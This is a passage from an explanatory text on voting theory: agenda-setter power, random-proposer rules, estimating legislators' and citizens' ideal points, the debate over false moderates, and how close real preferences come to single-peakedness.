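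In some bodies, the setter can also propose a replacement after a proposal passes. McKelvey's theorem showed how a setter might use this to lead voters from any package to any other, but it assumed that voters never look ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when voters do look ahead.

Their model has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the setter proposes something, and whatever wins becomes the status quo for the next. Only the final result matters. The setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result and can't make binding promises about later ones. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

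For a single budget, the extra rounds again change nothing. Once 48 million has passed, no larger budget can defeat it, and the setter doesn't want a smaller one. But the result is very different when majorities cycle. Ali and colleagues give an example with four policies:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | z | x | y | w |
| Second choice | w | y | z | x |
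| Third choice | x | z | w | y |
| Fourth choice | y | w | x | z |

The status quo is z. All three voters prefer it to w, the setter's favourite. With three rounds, the setter can still get w, even though the voters see what is coming:

1. In the last round, the setter can turn z into y, y into x, or x into w, because a majority prefers the new policy each time.
2. With two rounds left and z in force, the setter proposes y. If it fails, the final result is y anyway. If it passes, the setter turns it into x in the last round. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they vote for the proposal, and the result is x.
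3. With three rounds left, the setter again proposes y. If it fails, the result is x, as in step 2. If it passes, the same reasoning shows that the setter can move from y to x and then to w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y, and the final result is w.

Voters 1 and 3 help the setter at every stage because the alternative at that stage is x, which they like even less than w. Both would be better off if they could agree at the start to reject everything, but in the model they cannot hold each other to such an agreement.

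Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, setters can always obtain their favourite policy if every other policy has some alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. A single budget doesn't meet this condition, because at any level between the median voter's ideal point and the setter's, no change benefits both. With three or more issues and symmetric preferences, the condition almost always holds, and setters can get as close as they like to their ideal package. A setter who controls one budget therefore has a reason to combine it with other issues, even those where the setter is already satisfied.

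The deadline is essential in this model. Suppose the process ends only when the setter stops proposing changes or loses a vote. If x passed, the setter would then propose w, so a vote for x would amount to a vote for w. Everyone prefers z to w, so the voters would reject x. They can safely accept y, because a majority would refuse to move from y to w. The setter therefore gets only y. Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, find a similar limit when members divide up benefits. A majority of members protect one another's shares, because each would be in a weaker position later if another lost out.

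Duggan and Ma's model has no deadline, but the first proposal to pass is final. With three or more issues, a setter facing very patient voters then almost always gets close to his or her ideal package. Together, these models suggest that a setter needs a way to make a decision final, either a deadline or a rule against reopening it.

### Taking turns to propose

The obvious remedy for a setter's power is to let other people make proposals. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2025) studies a rule with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal, and the winner of the vote between it and the status quo becomes the status quo for the next round.

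Suppose there are two rounds, the status quo is 12, and chance picks E to propose first. E wants 60 million and could propose 48. But someone else may propose next, and against a status quo of either 12 or 48, each voter could pass the following budget in the last round:

| Last proposer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final budget | 12 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 48 |

If E proposes 48, E risks ending up with a very small budget. A proposal of 30 would pass, and nobody could change it in the last round. If losses grow with the square of the distance from a voter's ideal point, E's average loss is about 1,035 from proposing 48 and 900 from proposing 30. E therefore proposes 30, the median budget, despite wanting twice as much. The other voters would also propose 30, so the result is the same whoever goes first.

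Gersbach and Valkanova prove that this works in two rounds for a large electorate if ideal points are spread fairly symmetrically, or if neither the status quo nor the first proposer is too extreme. The exception is when most voters are near one end of the axis and both the status quo and the proposer are far toward the other. Such a proposer takes a risk by proposing his or her own ideal point instead of the median. But at least half the members would propose the median in any round before the last, so the chance of reaching it within six rounds is over 96.8%.

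These results assume that preferences are symmetric and that everyone knows the distribution of ideal points. They also depend on how much the members dislike risk. If losses grew only in proportion to distance, E's average loss would be 29 with a proposal of 48 and 30 with a proposal at the median of 30, so E would no longer propose the median.

Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, offers a different rule, under which members must choose between proposing and voting. If only one member proposes, that proposal takes effect without a vote. If several do, the members who didn't propose vote between two of the proposals, chosen at random.

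With the five voters, one stable outcome is for C alone to propose, which makes the budget 30. If E also proposed 60, E would lose the right to vote and D, who likes 30 and 60 equally, would abstain, so A and B would defeat E's proposal. None of the other voters can do better by also making a proposal.

With an even number of members, the rule can fail badly. Suppose four members have ideal points of 10, 20, 80 and 90. If the members at 10 and 90 make the proposals and the other two vote, the vote is tied, and a coin toss sets the budget at 10 or 90. Gersbach shows that no member can gain by acting differently, although all four would prefer a budget of 50 to the coin toss if their losses grow with the square of the distance. Adding an artificial voter to make the number odd, and putting all the proposals through knockout votes, leaves the median as the only stable result.

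Gersbach knows of no real body that uses this procedure. The procedure also assumes that members know one another's ideal points, so that all of them, including C, know that C is the median voter.

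## How are ideal points estimated from votes?

So far we have known the ideal point of each of the five voters. A researcher studying a real group usually has only a record of its members' votes and must infer their ideal points from it.

### Unfolding rankings

The American psychologist Clyde Coombs showed in the 1950s how to estimate ideal points from rankings. If a voter has symmetric preferences, folding the axis at the voter's ideal point puts the options in order of their distance from that point, which is the voter's ranking. Coombs's method, called unfolding, reverses this. He started with several voters' rankings and looked for a single axis that would produce each ranking when folded at that voter's ideal point.

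If we know where the options are, a ranking narrows the ideal point to a short interval. For example, C ranks the five budgets in the order 30, 20, 45, 10, 60. As we saw earlier, preferring 20 to 45 puts C's ideal point below 32.5. C also prefers 45 to 10, which puts the ideal point above 27.5.

Even if we know only the order of the options, we can learn something about the distances between them from voters' rankings. Take four options in the order w, x, y, z, and a voter who prefers y to x but w to z. This voter's ideal point is to the right of the midpoint of x and y and to the left of the midpoint of w and z. So (x + y)/2 < (w + z)/2, which rearranges to x − w < z − y, meaning that the gap between w and x is smaller than the gap between y and z. If another voter preferred x to y but z to w, the gap between w and x would have to be the larger one. Two of the four voters in the earlier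 example, whose preferences no spacing could make symmetric, conflict in this way.

Unfolding therefore requires data that meet strict conditions. Elkind and colleagues compare conditions on preferences, and symmetric preferences on a line are the most restrictive of those that guarantee a weak Condorcet winner. A single careless ranking can mean that no axis fits all the rankings. Legislatures also rarely record rankings. They record roll calls, which list who voted yes and who voted no.

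### The probability of a yes vote

A model of roll calls has to allow for votes that don't fit. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that a voter's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and the ideal point. They then add a random error to the voter's utility from each option. The error covers everything else that might affect the vote, such as a mistake or a favour to a colleague. The probability of a yes vote follows in four steps:

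1. A voter with ideal point x gets utility −(x − p)² plus an error from the proposal p, and −(x − q)² plus another error from the status quo q.
2. Without the errors, the proposal's advantage is (x − q)² − (x − p)², which equals 2(p − q)(x − (p + q)/2).
3. The voter votes yes if this advantage is greater than the status quo's error minus the proposal's error. Assume that this difference in errors has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error scale.
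4. The probability of a yes vote is then Φ(2(p − q)(x − (p + q)/2)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

A voter at the cutpoint, (p + q)/2, votes yes half the time. As σ shrinks towards zero, the model approaches the earlier rule that everyone on one side of the cutpoint votes yes and everyone on the other side votes no.

Here are the probabilities for the five voters in two quite different votes:

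| | A (10) | B (20) | C (30) | D (45) | E (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 12, p = 48, σ = 1,080 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| q = 29, p = 31, σ = 60 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The rows are identical because the formula reduces to Φ((x − 30)/15) in both cases. We can estimate the cutpoint and how sharply voters divide around it, but not the two positions, because a big change with a lot of noise can produce the same votes as a small change with little noise.

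This is a serious limitation for studying agenda setters. The first row is the budget-maximiser's best proposal against a status quo of 12, and the second is a trivial increase that hardly exploits anyone. Votes alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, so the Oregon studies needed the reversion from school finance records.

The model also assumes symmetric preferences. If all five voters dislike overspending twice as much as underspending, a proposal of 45 against a status quo of 12 has a cutpoint of 34, as we saw earlier. A researcher who found that cutpoint, knew the status quo and assumed symmetry would conclude that the proposal was 56.

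### Estimating ideal points and cutpoints together

With real roll calls, we know neither the ideal points nor the cutpoints, so we usually look for values that make the recorded votes probable. In the example above, the chance that C, D and E vote yes while A and B vote no is about 28%, and the chance of the reverse pattern is about 0.004%. If the record showed the reverse pattern, we would look for different ideal points or a different cutpoint.

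A longer record narrows down each voter's position. Suppose we know that three proposed increases had cutpoints of 15, 30 and 45, and that the votes were as noisy as in the table. The best-fitting ideal point is about 39 for someone who voted yes, yes, no, and about 21 for someone who voted yes, no, no. Someone who voted yes all three times has no best-fitting ideal point, because moving the estimate further to the right always makes those votes more probable. To separate big spenders from very big spenders, we need votes on which they disagree, or an extra assumption about how far out an ideal point is likely to be.

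Each legislator adds one unknown, the ideal point, and each roll call adds two, the cutpoint and the sharpness of the division. Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 unknowns for one Senate with 100 members and 534 contested votes. They start with vague assumptions about all of them. A computer then uses provisional ideal points to estimate the cutpoints by ordinary regression, and uses those cutpoints to estimate the ideal points again. It repeats this many times with random variation, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain each estimate is.

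The uncertainty can matter for theories of gridlock. For the Senate of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues estimated a 98% probability that Susan Collins was the 50th senator from the left. But 22 senators had a noticeable chance of being the 33rd, whose vote would decide whether the Senate could override a veto. The 33rd senator's position on the axis was still quite certain, because those 22 senators were all close together.

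Clinton and Jackman (2009) treat abstentions as if they happened at random. But if members abstain when they are nearly indifferent, an abstention is evidence that the member's ideal point is near the cutpoint, and the estimates don't use that evidence.

### Fixing the scale and the direction

The votes don't determine where zero is, how long a unit is or which end is the left. All the probabilities stay the same if we add 100 to every ideal point and cutpoint, if we double them and halve the sharpness of every vote, or if we swap left and right and reverse the sign of every vote's sharpness.

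Researchers have to set the scale's origin, unit and direction by convention. For a single dimension, Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing the positions of two senators from opposite ends, such as Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. Researchers can instead require the ideal points to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and then choose which end to call left. With two dimensions, they must fix the positions of three legislators.

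An ideal point of −0.5 therefore has no meaning in dollars. Comparisons over time are also difficult. If every senator moves to the right by the same amount and the proposals move with them, the votes don't change, so we can detect only movements relative to other senators.

An estimated ideal point summarises how someone votes, which can depend on their job as well as their preferences. Clinton and colleagues encountered this when they studied Senator James Jeffords, who left the Republican Party in 2001 and gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Jeffords's ideal point moved to the left relative to those of other senators. But the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, moved even more in rank, from about 10th from the left to about 41st, when he became majority leader. His opinions about policy seem unlikely to have changed so much in a few weeks.

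### NOMINATE and its rivals

Most published ideal points for the US Congress come from NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It also combines a spatial utility with random error, but its utility curve is bell-shaped. Clinton explains in *A Brief Primer on Ideal Point Estimates* that methods of this kind differ in what they assume about the utility and the error.

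The bell shape matters most for extremists. Suppose that, in millions, the status quo is 12, the proposal is 48 and the bell has a standard deviation of 20. A voter whose ideal point is 48 strongly prefers the proposal. For a voter whose ideal point is 100, both options are far into the tail of the bell, and the difference in utility is only about 4% as large. With squared losses, the difference would be nearly four times as large for the voter at 100 as for the voter at 48. NOMINATE therefore allows extremists to be almost indifferent between two options that are both far from their ideal points, while the quadratic model makes them the most predictable voters.

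With a bell-shaped curve, the distances to p and q no longer combine into a single cutpoint term, so NOMINATE can estimate the two positions separately. But these estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and the votes provide little independent evidence about that shape.

The two methods also measure uncertainty differently. According to Lewis and Poole, NOMINATE calculates the margin of error for a legislator's ideal point as if the positions of all the bills were known exactly, so it probably understates the uncertainty. A third method, by James Heckman and James Snyder, uses factor analysis, which finds a few underlying scores that account for the correlations between votes. It is quick, but it gives no margins of error and separates extremists less well.

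When there are many votes and one dimension fits well, the choice of method makes little difference. Clinton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between their estimates and NOMINATE's for the 1999–2000 House of Representatives.

### How well does one dimension fit Congress?

In that House, the quadratic model correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes, meaning it gave the member's actual vote a probability above 50%. Of the 1,073 contested roll calls, 1,007 clearly divided members along the axis. Only two of the other 66 were closer than 60–40.

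The 89.9% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many votes are lopsided. If a bill passes 90 to 10, guessing that everyone voted yes classifies 90% of the votes correctly. A fairer baseline is to guess that every member voted with the winning side on each roll call. NOMINATE's single-Congress version dropped about 200 of the 1,073 roll calls as too one-sided. If the winning side averaged 99% of the vote on those and two-thirds on the rest, the baseline would be right about 73% of the time. The model would then remove about 63% of the baseline's errors, which is still a large improvement for one number per member.

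A good fit doesn't prove that members' preferences lie on one line. If party leaders persuade members to vote together against their own inclinations, a one-dimensional model will fit better, and the parties will look further apart than their members' preferences are. Clinton and colleagues describe an extension that gives each party its own cutpoint on a vote. But this extension can estimate only the difference between the pressures on the two parties, and it can't distinguish party discipline from lobbying aimed at one party.

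### When the extremes vote together

All these models can misplace members when both ends of the axis vote against the middle. The quadratic model assumes that the probability of a yes vote only rises or only falls along the axis. But a member who wants to spend 100 million might reject the first of the three increases above (with cutpoints of 15, 30 and 45) in protest at how small it is, and vote for the other two. The best-fitting ideal point for this member is about 35, which puts the biggest spender in the group below the moderate who voted yes, yes, no, whom we placed at 39.

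The best-known case is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who entered the House in 2019 as a Democrat. Her stated positions are among the most left-wing in Congress, but NOMINATE placed her among the moderate Democrats. Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores, lists the votes responsible. On one, she was the only Democrat to vote no, and only ten Republicans voted yes. Lewis describes in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* how votes on funding for the border crisis then moved three of her allies towards the centre too.

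The nearer-option rule predicts that a left-wing member will vote for any small step to the left. But members might vote against a timid bill to show their frustration with it, or because they hope its defeat will lead to a better one, like the voters who reject a setter's first offer. They risk little by protesting when their party is going to win the vote anyway.

One solution is to let the probability of a yes vote rise and then fall along the axis, so that members at opposite ends can oppose the same bill. JBrandon Duck-Mayr and Jacob Montgomery published a model of this kind in 2023. It derives from Coombs's unfolding, since a member supports a bill that is close enough and rejects one too far away in either direction. Poole and Rosenthal had tried giving each vote two cutpoints in the 1990s and found little improvement, but Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found a meaningful improvement for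 the House of 2019–2020.

*Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) treats protest as a habit that only some members have. Its model applies the ordinary curve to most votes. But when at least 90% of the majority party votes yes, each majority-party member has a personal probability ρ of voting no in protest. If a member's ideology alone gives a probability P of voting yes, the probability becomes (1 − ρ)P.

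The model then gives less weight to votes that were probably protests. Suppose two members of the majority party each protest a fifth of the time and otherwise vote yes with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.25, based on their ideology, like E and B in the table. If the first member votes no, the probability that the vote was a protest is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 93%, so it hardly affects the estimated ideal point. If the second member votes no, the probability is only 25%, so the vote affects the estimate much more.

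For the House of 2021–2022, the standard model ranks the members of the "Squad", six outspoken progressive Democrats including Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal. The new model puts them among the seven most liberal members. Jared Golden, who also broke with the party at times, is the most moderate Democrat in both models because his other votes were moderate too.

Agreement with the Squad's reputation is a weak test of the model, since Fowler and Lewis built it partly to correct the Squad's scores. They also compared their estimates with scores based on campaign donations. Within the majority party, their estimates correlated better with the donation scores than the standard estimates did in 20 of 21 Congresses, and better than Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's did in seven of the ten where a comparison was possible. Donors may respond to a member's reputation as well as to policy,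 so this check isn't fully independent, but it covers many years before the Squad existed.

Adding more ideological dimensions to the standard model didn't reproduce the new scores. Changing the threshold from 90% to anything between 70% and 95% made no substantial difference.

Fowler and Lewis estimate that protest votes make up fewer than one in 500 votes since the late 1880s, and that they changed the result only twice. In most Congresses the old and new scores are nearly the same. The main historical exception is the House of 1903–1904, where Republican Edward Vreeland moves from 95th most conservative to second. The recent Congresses stand out because their protesters were mostly at the extremes, where a few odd votes can move a member past dozens of others. The standard scores are usually good enough for studying broad trends, but they are much less reliable for finding the most extreme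 member of the majority party.

### False moderates in surveys

Researchers also use these models to place ordinary citizens on a left-right axis, treating each policy question in a survey as a vote. Most people give some liberal answers and some conservative ones, so they end up near the middle.

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that many people with scores in the middle are not moderate. Someone who wants a far-left policy on health care and a far-right policy on immigration has two extreme views, but they average out to a score in the middle. According to Broockman, the scores measure how consistently someone takes one side but are a poor measure of how far they want policy to go.

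This can make a faithful representative look out of touch. Suppose a district has five voters and five issues. On each issue, three voters take the liberal side, and each voter is liberal on three issues and conservative on two. A legislator who always follows the majority takes five liberal positions, and so scores as more liberal than every voter. To match the voters' score, the legislator would have to defy the majority on two issues.

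Broockman tested the argument with a survey on 12 issues. Each question offered seven policies: a moderate one, one typical of each party, and two on each side that were more extreme than the party's usual position. On the typical issue, 18% of people chose the moderate policy and about 45% chose one of the four extreme ones. Yet most people's average answer was close to the middle. People with moderate scores on a separate set of 21 yes-or-no questions were just as likely to support extreme policies as people with liberal or conservative scores.

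Broockman asked 515 people the same questions twice, about two months apart. The average correlation was 0.56 between a person's two answers on the same issue, but only 0.13 between answers on different issues. Defenders of the scores had argued that people do have a position on the left-right axis, but that careless answers hide it. Careless answering should weaken both correlations, so a standard rough correction is to divide 0.13 by 0.56. Even then, the correlation between people's stable views on different issues is only about 0.23.

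Comparing citizens with legislators is also difficult because the two groups may not be answering the same question. Hill and Huber (2019), in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll‐Call “Votes”*, asked more than 9,000 people how they would vote on real bills. Telling them how each party had voted made their answers less centrist and closer to those of their own party's legislators. The effect was larger among people who felt less confident about judging the policy area. Some of the apparent gap between moderate citizens and extreme politicians may therefore come from what citizens don't know about the bills.

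### A model with three kinds of respondent

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) reply in *Moderates* that patterns of answers can separate real moderates from people who only look moderate. Suppose three yes-or-no questions have cutpoints at different places on the axis. Someone with a position on that axis gives the conservative answer to every question whose cutpoint is to their left and the liberal answer to the rest. Only four of the eight possible sets of answers fit this rule, so with enough questions a real moderate's mixture of answers should be predictable.

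Their model allows for three types of people:

- People whose answers follow the left-right axis, with the same kind of probability curve as in the model of Congress.
- People with real opinions that don't follow the axis. Each question has a fixed probability of a conservative answer, which is the same for everyone of this type.
- Inattentive people, who choose each answer with a probability of one half.

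Fowler and colleagues applied this to 285,485 responses to American surveys from 2010 to 2018. They estimated that 72.8% of people fit the axis, 20.7% had real opinions that didn't fit, and 6.5% were inattentive. The share that fit ranged from 62% to 82% across surveys.

They checked the classification with two questions, one on abolishing the minimum wage and one on raising it to $15 an hour. Respondents classed as moderates were more likely than the other groups to reject both proposals, as real moderates should. They also took fewer extreme positions on a separate set of questions, contrary to Broockman's finding.

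Even by this count, false moderates are common. Among people with scores near the average, the probability of fitting the axis was usually a little over one half, and nearly all of the rest had real opinions that didn't fit. The 72.8% figure is higher because it includes consistent liberals and conservatives, who almost always fit.

The wording of survey questions makes ideal points harder to estimate. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *Moderate voters matter* (2023), Anthony Fowler points out that pollsters prefer questions that divide the public about equally. Such questions have cutpoints near the middle, so they do little to separate moderate liberals from extreme ones.

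### A line against a point

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, object that the competition between the three types is unfair. People of the first type can be anywhere on a line, so that type covers many different patterns of answers. The second type has one set of probabilities for everyone, which amounts to a single point. It can describe a group of like-minded libertarians, for example, but it can't also describe people with the opposite combination of views. The model still has to assign those people to a type, and the first type usually fits them better.

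To see how much this matters, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 respondents whose true views they knew. A third had unrelated views across 15 policy areas, a third had views that depended partly on a general ideology, and a third had views that depended on it entirely. Each simulated respondent answered 75 questions, and Broockman and Lauderdale then fitted the three-type model to the answers.

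| True type of respondent | Classed as fitting the axis | Classed as moderate |
|---|---|---|
| No general ideology | 75% | 44% |
| Partly ideological | 88% | 24% |
| Fully ideological | 94% | 18% |

All three groups held moderate views on individual issues equally often, but the model classified people with no general ideology as moderates more than twice as often as it did fully ideological people.

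In another test, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated every respondent with the same process, which reproduced the correlations between questions in the real surveys. The share of people the model classified as fitting the axis was still about the same as in the real data. So the 72.8% can't be a reliable count of a distinct type of person, because the model produces about the same figure when there are no distinct types.

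When Fowler and colleagues gave the first type two dimensions instead of one, fewer people fell into the second type. They take this as a sign that public opinion has more structure than the one-dimensional count suggests. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that two dimensions can fit even more patterns than one, so more people would be assigned to the first type whatever their views were.

Other studies that Broockman and Lauderdale cite suggest a much weaker role for ideology. One dimension explains about 30% of the variation in people's answers, and about 25% of the variation that is stable over time. These figures don't directly contradict the 72.8% figure, which is a share of people rather than of variation. A person can fit the dimension better than two crude alternatives and still hold many views that it doesn't predict.

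The objection mainly weakens the head count. It has less force against the minimum-wage result, which shows that many of the people classed as moderates did hold a middle position on that issue.

### Newer evidence on moderates

*A Political Spectrograph*, a draft by Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026), approaches the question without yes-or-no answers. About 500 American adults placed themselves on a 100-point scale from liberal to conservative, first in general and then on each of 13 issues. The positions of self-described moderates varied more from issue to issue than those of liberals and conservatives, which suggests that moderates aren't all consistently centrist. People near the ends of a scale have less room to vary, but simulations showed that this couldn't account for the whole difference. People's general self-placement still closely matched their average position across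 the issues, so the left-right scale is informative even for people with mixed views.

The dispute has practical consequences, because moderates change their votes more often than other people. Fowler and colleagues estimate that moderates respond four to five times as strongly to candidates' ideology in House elections as liberals and conservatives do. A candidate can win moderates over by moving to the centre if they want centrist policies, but no single move will please them all if they want different mixtures of left-wing and right-wing policies. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter on polling, reports a new experiment by Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which candidates who moved to the middle ground between the parties gained only one to two percentage points of vote margin. Voters had full information about the candidates' positions, so the gain in a real campaign would be about half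 that or less, according to the newsletter. A small gain would follow from Broockman's account, but strong party loyalty would also produce one.

Better data could settle more of this than better models. A yes-or-no answer only places someone on one side of a cutpoint, so it cannot show that they want a policy in the middle. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering people a range of policies on each issue and asking the same people again later. A conservative's liberal answer on abortion might be a mistake if they give it once, but it is probably their real view if they give it every time.

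## Are people's preferences over policies single-peaked?

Someone with a far-left view on health care and a far-right view on immigration can still have single-peaked preferences on each issue. Black's theorem only requires the options in one decision, such as the possible budgets for a library, to be ordered along one axis. But every voter's preferences must be single-peaked on that same axis, and in a large group somebody's almost certainly won't be. It is more useful to ask how many voters meet this condition, and whether that is enough to avoid a majority cycle.

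### Measuring how close a profile comes

Proximity to single-peakedness is the largest share of voters whose rankings fit one common axis. A ranking of three options fits an axis unless it puts the middle option last, so on the best axis, the middle option is the one the fewest voters rank last. If 50% of voters rank the large budget last, 40% the small one and 10% the medium one, the best axis has the medium budget in the middle, and proximity is 0.9. In the library council, each budget comes last for one of the three members, so proximity is two-thirds.

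Proximity can't fall below two-thirds with three options, because each ranking fits two-thirds of the possible axes. The same argument gives a floor of 2^(k−1)/k! for k options, as long as nobody is indifferent between any two. For example, *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) lists the eight axes, out of 24, that a ranking of four options fits. The floor is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five. A profile is exactly at the floor if every possible ranking is equally common.

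A proximity of 0.7 is therefore poor for three options but good for five. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) subtracts the floor from the proximity and divides by one minus the floor, so that issues with different numbers of options can be compared. The result is 0 at the floor and 1 when everyone's preferences fit. A proximity of 0.7 becomes 0.10 with three options and 0.65 with five.

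### How close is close enough?

In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi simulated groups of voters who ranked three options at random. A group was less likely to have a majority cycle when a larger share of its voters had single-peaked preferences on the same axis. For any given share, larger groups were also less likely to have a cycle.

Feld and Grofman explain this by pairing off voters with opposite rankings. Someone who ranks the budgets small, medium, large and someone who ranks them large, medium, small cancel each other out in every pairwise vote. If people who don't fit the axis have random rankings, most of them cancel out in a large electorate, and the voters who do fit decide the result. For example, if 10,000 people rank the options at random, the margin between any two options will typically be about 100 votes, so another 500 people who share one ranking would almost always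 determine the outcome.

But voters who don't fit may not have random rankings. Feld and Grofman give an example in which a single voter causes a cycle. Here it is with 101 voters and the three library budgets:

| | 50 voters | 50 voters | 1 voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | small | medium | large |
| Second choice | medium | large | small |
| Third choice | large | small | medium |

Small beats medium by 51 votes to 50, medium beats large by 100 to 1, and large beats small by 51 to 50. These majorities form a cycle even though 100 of the 101 voters fit the axis from small to large, which gives a proximity of 0.99. Cycles are possible in some electorates at any proximity below 1, however high.

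Two of these votes are extremely close, though, and when most voters fit the axis, a cycle can occur only if at least one vote is fairly close. Suppose 90% of voters fit, and small beats medium while large beats small, as in the table. Anyone in both majorities ranks the budgets large, small, medium, and so doesn't fit. The two majorities can therefore share at most 10% of the voters, so their sizes add up to at most 110%, and at least one of them must be 55% or less. By the same argument, if proximity is S, any cycle of three options must include at least one majority no larger than 1 − S/2.

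### What ranked ballots show

Many studies of voting rules use simulated voters whose preferences are single-peaked by design. According to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), one-dimensional models are so popular that voting software now includes tools for generating ballots from them. These studies can show how a voting rule would work if preferences were single-peaked, but we need real ballots to find out whether they are.

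Little research has measured whether people's preferences over policies are single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, knew of only one earlier team, Sui and colleagues, that had measured how far real elections are from being single-peaked. That team found that most were far from it. Boehmer and Schaar assembled 7,582 new "elections", but these are mostly sports results, music charts and rankings of cities or universities, so we can learn little from them about political preferences.

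Scottish voters rank candidates in local council elections, and Scotland has published many of their ballots. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) examines nearly 5.5 million of them. Only 13% are complete, and 14% rank just one candidate.

Incomplete ballots are harder to test. *Map of Elections* (2024) uses the interval form of the definition, which we can apply to the candidates that an incomplete ballot ranks. A ballot that ranks only one candidate fits every axis, so a good score may only mean that many voters ranked only a few candidates.

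Voters in Edinburgh's Pentland Hills ward clearly did not have single-peaked preferences in 2017. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) reports that they cast 11,315 ballots for seven candidates and used 1,238 of the 8,659 possible kinds of ballot.

We can count the kinds of ballot that are single-peaked on a given axis of seven candidates. If a ballot ranks three candidates, for instance, they must be adjacent on the axis. There are five such groups, each with four single-peaked orderings, which makes 20 kinds of ballot. There are 7, 12, 32 and 48 kinds that rank one, two, four and five candidates, and 64 that rank all seven. Ranking six candidates also determines who comes last, so those ballots are counted as complete rankings. The total is 183.

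At least 1,055 of the kinds of ballot that voters cast don't fit single-peaked preferences, whichever axis we choose. Even if only one person cast each kind, those people would make up 9% of voters. The true share could be much higher, because this count doesn't include how many people cast each kind.

As we saw earlier, Scottish elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner, so single-peaked preferences don't seem necessary to produce one. Preferences over candidates are also less likely to be single-peaked than preferences over policies, because voters may care about a candidate's competence or where the candidate lives, and neither is a position on a left-right scale.

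### Preferences before and after discussion

List and colleagues used deliberative polls to measure how close people's preferences over policies are to single-peakedness. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Those who accept receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. At the end they answer the same questions again.

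The study covers nine polls and thirteen issues on which participants ranked three to five options. Nine of the issues come from Texas, where electricity companies asked residents how to meet future demand and what goals to pursue. The others are Australia's choice between the Queen and a president, the future of the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut. The New Haven questions were whether the airport should expand, keep or end its passenger service, and whether nearby towns should share the property taxes from new businesses.

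On average, proximity rose by 0.101, from 0.506 to 0.607. List and colleagues divided the issues by how much public attention they had received before the poll:

| Attention beforehand | Issues | Proximity before | Proximity after | Rescaled, before | Rescaled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, New Haven tax sharing) | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Moderate (Texas electricity goals) | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
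| High (Australia, Britain, New Haven airport) | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The average rise was 0.134 on the ten issues with low or moderate attention, and about zero on the other three. List and colleagues had expected this pattern. They reasoned that people have already discussed prominent issues, so their preferences should be fairly close to single-peaked before the weekend begins.

The rescaled figures make this explanation less convincing. Before the polls, preferences on prominent issues were only slightly closer to single-peaked than those on obscure issues, and they had plenty of room to become more so. After the polls, preferences on the obscure issues were much closer to single-peaked. Since there were only three prominent issues, the lack of change could also come from something particular to them.

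In Australia, the best-fitting axis changed. Participants ranked three possible heads of state: a president elected by the people, a president appointed by parliament, and the Queen. Before the weekend, the elected president was in the middle of the best-fitting axis. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and had also replaced the elected president as the Condorcet winner. Proximity fell from 0.828 to 0.776, mainly because many less informed participants still had rankings that fit the old axis.

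### Who changed, and how?

The increase did not come from people agreeing on the best option. List and colleagues measured this agreement by summing the squares of each option's share of first choices, which gives roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite. Agreement fell on nine of the thirteen issues, and by 0.046 on average across all thirteen.

In the poll for SWEPCO, one of the Texas companies, 103 of the 149 participants who had a single favourite beforehand wanted new wind or solar power. Afterwards, 115 preferred conservation, 65 wind or solar, 29 fossil fuels and 15 buying electricity from elsewhere. The chance of two people sharing a favourite fell from 52% to 37%, but proximity to single-peakedness rose from 0.405 to 0.556.

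The poll had 232 participants, so 83 had no single favourite before the weekend, and only eight had none afterwards. Proximity counts everyone, including people who have no preference between the options and so don't fit any axis. If we assume that nobody without a single favourite fit, the share of the others who fit fell from about 63% to 58%. Repeating this calculation for all thirteen issues cuts the average rise from about 10 percentage points to about 5. Some of the reported increase may therefore come from people forming an opinion for the first time, rather than rearranging their opinions along a shared axis. On tax sharing in New Haven, the increase remains large, from 57% to 82%.

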